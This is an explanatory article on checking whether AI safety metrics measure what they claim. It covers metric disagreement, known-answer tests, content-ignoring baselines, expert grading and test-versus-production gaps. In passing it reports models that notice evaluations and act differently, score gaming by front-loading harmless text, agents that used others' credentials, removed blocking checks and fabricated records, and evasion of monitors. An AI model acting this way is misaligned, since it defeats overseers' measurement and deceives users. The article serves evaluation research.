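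| The optimiser exploited a flaw in A | The gap grows with optimisation pressure, and experts see no improvement in the answers that raised A |
| Both metrics have flaws | Experts or real use contradict A on some answers and B on others |

Noise is the easiest explanation to check. If each metric has 100 pass-or-fail items and the model passes about half, each score has a standard error of 5 points. The 8-point gap between the two changes depends on four such scores, one before and one after for each metric, so its standard error is about 10 points if the errors are independent. With 1,000 items per metric it would be about 3 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* suggests at least 1,000 distinct items for simple single-turn tests but only 100 for complex conversations, and 100 is too few to interpret a gap like this one.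 Selecting a model for its score on A can also widen the gap by chance, unless the developer scores A again on fresh items.

The gap between metrics A and B may grow with optimisation pressure because A has a flaw, but it also grows when training improves only one part of the property. Researchers have to examine the trained model's answers to tell these cases apart. If A rewards apologies, deleting them from the answers should remove the gain on A without changing the experts' ratings. If A covers openly harmful requests and B covers disguised ones, experts should find that the model does refuse more of the openly harmful requests.

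When both metrics have flaws, replacing one with the other doesn't help. For example, metric A might reward apologies while metric B penalises short answers. A model that learned to refuse with a brief apology would then score too high on A and too low on B.

### When low agreement is no fault

Bollen and Lennox (1991), in *Conventional Wisdom on Measurement*, distinguished properties that cause their indicators from properties that consist of them. Body temperature causes the readings on two thermometers, so if the readings disagree, at least one thermometer is faulty. The Apgar score for newborns consists of its indicators. A doctor or midwife gives 0, 1 or 2 points each for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour, and adds them up. A baby can have a strong heartbeat and poor colour without either observation being wrong.

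If a property causes two metrics' scores and the metrics' errors are independent, the correlation between the metrics is the product of their correlations with the property. Two metrics that each correlate with the property at 0.9 should correlate with each other at 0.81. If they correlate with each other at only 0.2, at least one correlates with the property at 0.45 or less.

A third metric can help to identify which one. The squared correlation of A with the property is then

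*r*(A, B) × *r*(A, C) / *r*(B, C).

Suppose the correlations are 0.72 between A and B, 0.18 between A and C, and 0.16 between B and C. The formula puts A's correlation with the property at 0.9, B's at 0.8 and C's at 0.2, so C is the poor measure. But if A and B agree only because they use the same judge, C will wrongly appear to be the poor measure.

When a property consists of its indicators, the indicators don't have to agree. They can have any correlation, even a negative one, and leaving one out changes what the total measures. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* used the Apgar score, which adds up five signs of a newborn's health, to defend bias benchmarks that rank models differently.

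The distinction matters even more when a system is optimised against one of the metrics. If the property should cause both scores, a gain on one that doesn't carry over to the other is a warning sign, since cooling a thermometer lowers its reading without curing the fever. If the two scores instead measure different parts of the property, the gain may be real progress on one part. Improving a baby's breathing, for example, improves its condition even if its colour stays the same.

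Anthropic's advice treats safe responses to sensitive requests as having at least two parts. Its wellbeing guidance recommends measuring both harmful compliance and excessive refusal, and giving each dimension its own pass or fail. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation by whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe that harm would be. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports the post's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. The model would score well on a refusal metric but fail to direct people in crisis to human help. A negative correlation between refusal and over-refusal benchmarks is therefore not evidence that either is wrong.

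A metric that scores single replies and one that scores whole conversations can also disagree when neither is wrong. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic fails a model if any reply in a simulated conversation is inappropriate. Under that rule, a model with an independent 5% chance of an inappropriate reply at each turn passes 95% of single-turn tests but only 77% of five-turn conversations.

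A developer could explain away almost any disagreement by saying that the property has several parts. To prevent this, the developer should name the parts before seeing the scores and then show that each metric measures its own part.

### Known-answer tests

A **known-answer test** checks whether a metric correctly ranks two examples whose order the researcher already knows. The researcher doesn't need to know the true score of either example. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, applied the idea to six metrics for explanations of models that make predictions from tables of data. The explanations describe how each feature affects the prediction, usually as a curve.

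Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged each explanation in four ways. For three versions, they added random noise to the curve, with a standard deviation of half, one or two times the curve's amplitude. For the fourth, they shuffled the curve's values, matching them to the wrong feature values. They changed the explanations rather than the data because noisy data could have changed which explanation was correct.

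They then counted how often each metric scored the intact explanation better than the damaged one, across 13 datasets and four kinds of model. Random scoring would give a rate of 0.5.

| Metric | Least noise | Most noise | Shuffled | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.940 | 0.994 | 0.998 | 0.980 |
| Selbæk and Hammer's own metric | 0.932 | 0.981 | 0.995 | 0.967 |
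| Max-sensitivity | 0.957 | 0.961 | 0.956 | 0.958 |
| Infidelity | 0.757 | 0.962 | 0.347 | 0.738 |
| Sparseness | 0.368 | 0.364 | 0.291 | 0.346 |
| Complexity | 0.341 | 0.338 | 0.283 | 0.324 |

The damaged explanation usually scored better on sparseness and complexity. Both measure how far an explanation concentrates on a few features, and noise tends to exaggerate some feature at random. Neither is a faithfulness metric, so both may still measure concentration correctly. But it would be a mistake to report them beside faithfulness metrics as further evidence that an explanation is good.

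Infidelity is a more serious case because researchers do use it to measure faithfulness. It detected heavy noise but usually scored shuffled curves better than intact ones, probably because it responds mainly to the size of the effects, which shuffling preserves. This flaw did not show up in passive agreement. When Selbæk and Hammer ranked the four explanation methods for each model, their own metric correlated almost as well with infidelity (0.433 on average) as with faithfulness correlation (0.452), which was the best metric in the test.

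Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Max-sensitivity did well, but it measures only how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. An explanation that was identical for every input would get a perfect score, and the test didn't include that kind of damage. Selbæk and Hammer also warn that damaging the curves may have favoured some metrics over others, but a faithfulness metric that rates shuffled curves as better than intact ones is still wrong.

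Similar tests work on safety judges. In *How Safe is Your Safety Metric?*, Fandina, Choshen and colleagues (2024) took prompts and answers that a judge had rated unsafe and joined them in groups of four. Each group should still be unsafe, but a judge based on GPT-3.5 rated 203 of 1,000 groups safe. GPT-4o rated only two safe, but its verdicts depended heavily on the order of the answers. In groups of 16 answers of mixed safety, it rated about 80% of the groups safe when the safest answers came first and 1% when the most harmful came first. This test needs no human labels, because at least one of two opposite verdicts on the same material must be wrong.

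These judges are old, and the experiment used one set of prompts. But the order effect suggests that training could raise a score without making answers safer, by teaching the model to begin every answer with something harmless. To investigate a disputed gain, researchers should imitate whatever the trained model has started to do. For example, they could add its new opening phrases to the untrained model's harmful answers and see whether A or B rises, since this change should not affect a safety score.

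### Baselines that ignore the content

A metric may also reward something unrelated to the property. One way to check is to score a rule that has no access to what the metric is supposed to evaluate. For example, a rule that labels every R-Judge record unsafe beat five real models on F1.

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) gives an example from interpretability research, the study of what happens inside AI models. Researchers split a language model's internal activity into many features and have another model write an explanation of what each feature responds to. To score an explanation, a third model reads the explanation alongside short passages with some words or word fragments marked, and judges whether the marked ones fit it.

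Neuronpedia, a public database of such features, cuts its passages to 17 tokens (words or parts of words) around the token where the feature responds most strongly. In 91.3% of the passages that activate a feature, that token is the ninth. Chen therefore tested a rule that ignores the explanation and answers yes whenever the ninth token is marked. Over 1,001 stored runs, the rule's balanced accuracy was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had scored the explanations.

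The exact figure is uncertain because Neuronpedia didn't store the marks and Chen had to rebuild them from the program's code. With marks placed at random in the passages that don't activate the feature, the rule scored 0.880 and no longer beat the language models in a clear majority of runs. A rule that only counts the marks, and so doesn't depend on their exact positions, scored 0.969.

The language models may not have taken the shortcut, even though the baseline scores this well with it. They rarely followed the ninth token in the few cases where it pointed to the wrong answer (16 for each model). A model trained on the stored passages is more likely to use the shortcut. A small scorer that Chen trained on them lost 63% of its score on passages cut at random points, though some of that loss may have come from differences in the passages' length and content. A second scorer of the same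 design, trained without any explanations, still reached 83% of the first one's score on held-out stored passages.

Chen proposes that a score should count as evidence about an explanation only if it is higher than the score of the best rule that ignores the explanation, and drops to that rule's level or below when researchers swap in the wrong explanations. A commercial model called Jev met both conditions on the randomly cut passages. Its predictions of where a feature would respond had a correlation of 0.331 with the real responses. The correlation was 0.013 when the explanations were shuffled, and 0.015 for the best rule based on position.

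For a refusal metric, one could test a simple rule that always returns the same polite apology, or one that classifies answers by length alone. If such a rule scores well on metric A but not on metric B, a gain on A that B does not show needs stronger evidence.

### Human experts

An AI judge's errors can favour one side of a disagreement. According to Business Standard, Anthropic warns that judges may overlook harmful information, favour long answers and prefer models from their own developer. A judge may also pass an answer that gives harmful instructions because a warning comes first. Anthropic's wellbeing guidance recommends using a different model as the judge, reading some transcripts by hand and reporting how often the judge agrees with human experts.

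Experts can settle which of two metrics is more accurate by reading only the answers on which the metrics disagree. Suppose metrics A and B give the same verdict on 900 of a trained model's answers and opposite verdicts on 100. If experts agree with B on 70 of the disputed answers and with A on 30, B is more accurate by 40 answers in 1,000, or 4 percentage points. The other 900 answers don't affect this difference, because on each of them the metrics are either both right or both wrong.

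But the disputed answers don't show whether B is accurate overall. Suppose the experts also read 100 of the 900 undisputed answers and reject the shared verdict on 20. This suggests that both metrics are wrong on about 180 of the 900, so A makes about 250 errors in total and B about 210. A researcher who read only the disputed answers would have missed the flaw that the metrics share, which causes most of the errors.

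The experts should grade the trained model's answers, not those of ordinary models, without knowing the metrics' scores or which model wrote each answer. Even then, they can help only as far as they agree on what the property is. Experts in the survey by Ye and colleagues did not reliably recognise softened criticism as sycophantic. If two sycophancy metrics disagree over softened criticism, researchers need to settle the definition before they can say which metric is wrong.

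### Behaviour in real use

A safety metric should predict what a model does when people use it. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, checked this for six models at OpenAI by comparing their behaviour in a test of whether AI agents respect warnings with their behaviour in similar situations in real use. The real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

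All six models did worse on the test than in production, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. This is the opposite of the usual fear, that models behave well only when they notice a test. The models often did notice, mentioning in their written reasoning that they were being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in production.

The models' success seemed to depend on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of those where they thought it tested resistance to malicious instructions, presumably because they treated the warning as an attack. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Saying only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference, but stating the right purpose raised the success rate substantially, and stating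 the wrong one lowered it substantially.

In a December 2026 post on how it measures alignment, OpenAI adds that models with better test scores still tended to behave better in production. The test therefore understated how safe the models were but was still useful for comparing them. Its usefulness was limited because the gap between test and production results varied so much. Two models that behaved equally well in production could differ by 27 points on the test if their gaps were at opposite ends of the range.

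Optimisation could make the comparison worse. The success rate across all attempts was 46.1%. If training taught a model only to recognise the purpose of the test, and its success rate rose to the 61.3% seen among correct guesses, the score would improve by about 15 points with no change in production. The experiment didn't include such training. According to Infobae, the test and production cases matched only approximately, and six models are a small sample.

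Production data also has faults. OpenAI notes that its monitors may miss misbehaviour, that users and tasks change, and that safeguards that block an action hide what the model would have done next. Rare failures may take a long time to appear. A fall in reported incidents after training could therefore mean that the model has improved, people are giving it easier tasks, or it has become better at avoiding the monitor.

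OpenAI reduces the differences in tasks by replaying anonymised conversations and letting different models continue from the same point, while another model simulates any tool responses. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* reports that models recognised these simulations as tests about as rarely as they suspected a test in production. In 8 of the 11 cases where the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulations predicted the new rate better than the previous model's rate did. Eleven cases is a small sample. Inconsistent tool responses can also still reveal that a task is artificial, and OpenAI expects newer models to notice such signs more easily, so later models may recognise simulations that current ones do not.

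OpenAI also uses AI agents as auditors, which vary tasks and settings to search for misbehaviour. They have found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress, and fabricated records to replace lost data without telling the user. A confirmed failure of this kind can show that two metrics that agree have both missed the same problem. But the auditors look for the worst cases, so their findings don't show how common a failure is. OpenAI builds new fixed tests from these findings, and systems can then be optimised against those tests too.

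### What a developer should report

Anthropic writes that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". According to Ryan, its three priorities are to define the property before testing, validate AI judges against people, and report statistical uncertainty. A developer could do all three and still mislead readers by not mentioning that it had trained the model on the same metric. When a safety claim rests on a metric that the developer also optimised, the report should include:

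- every metric that influenced training or selection, with its items, judge and scoring rule, including any "held-out" metric that helped to choose between versions;
- how strong the optimisation was, for example the number of training steps and candidates;
- scores before and after on fresh items, for the target metric and for at least one metric with different items and a different judge, with error margins and the results of an untargeted run;
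- the results of known-answer tests and the best score of a rule that ignores the content;
- how often experts agreed with each metric on the optimised model's answers, including answers on which the metrics agreed;
- how the scores compare with behaviour in real use, or a statement that nobody has checked.

The developer should also report every held-out metric it tried. Suppose it tries ten and none has really changed. If each has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant improvement by luck, and the metrics are independent, the chance that at least one does is 22%. Reporting only that metric would make the gain look real.

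In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends asking what the researchers behind any safety result measured and which claims the result supports. The model discussed earlier gained 30 points on the refusal benchmark it was trained on and 3 points on another. If the 3-point gain is larger than both the error margin and any gain in the untargeted run, the developer can say that training greatly improved the target score and that a small part of the gain carried over, but not that the model has become 30 points better at refusing dangerous requests.
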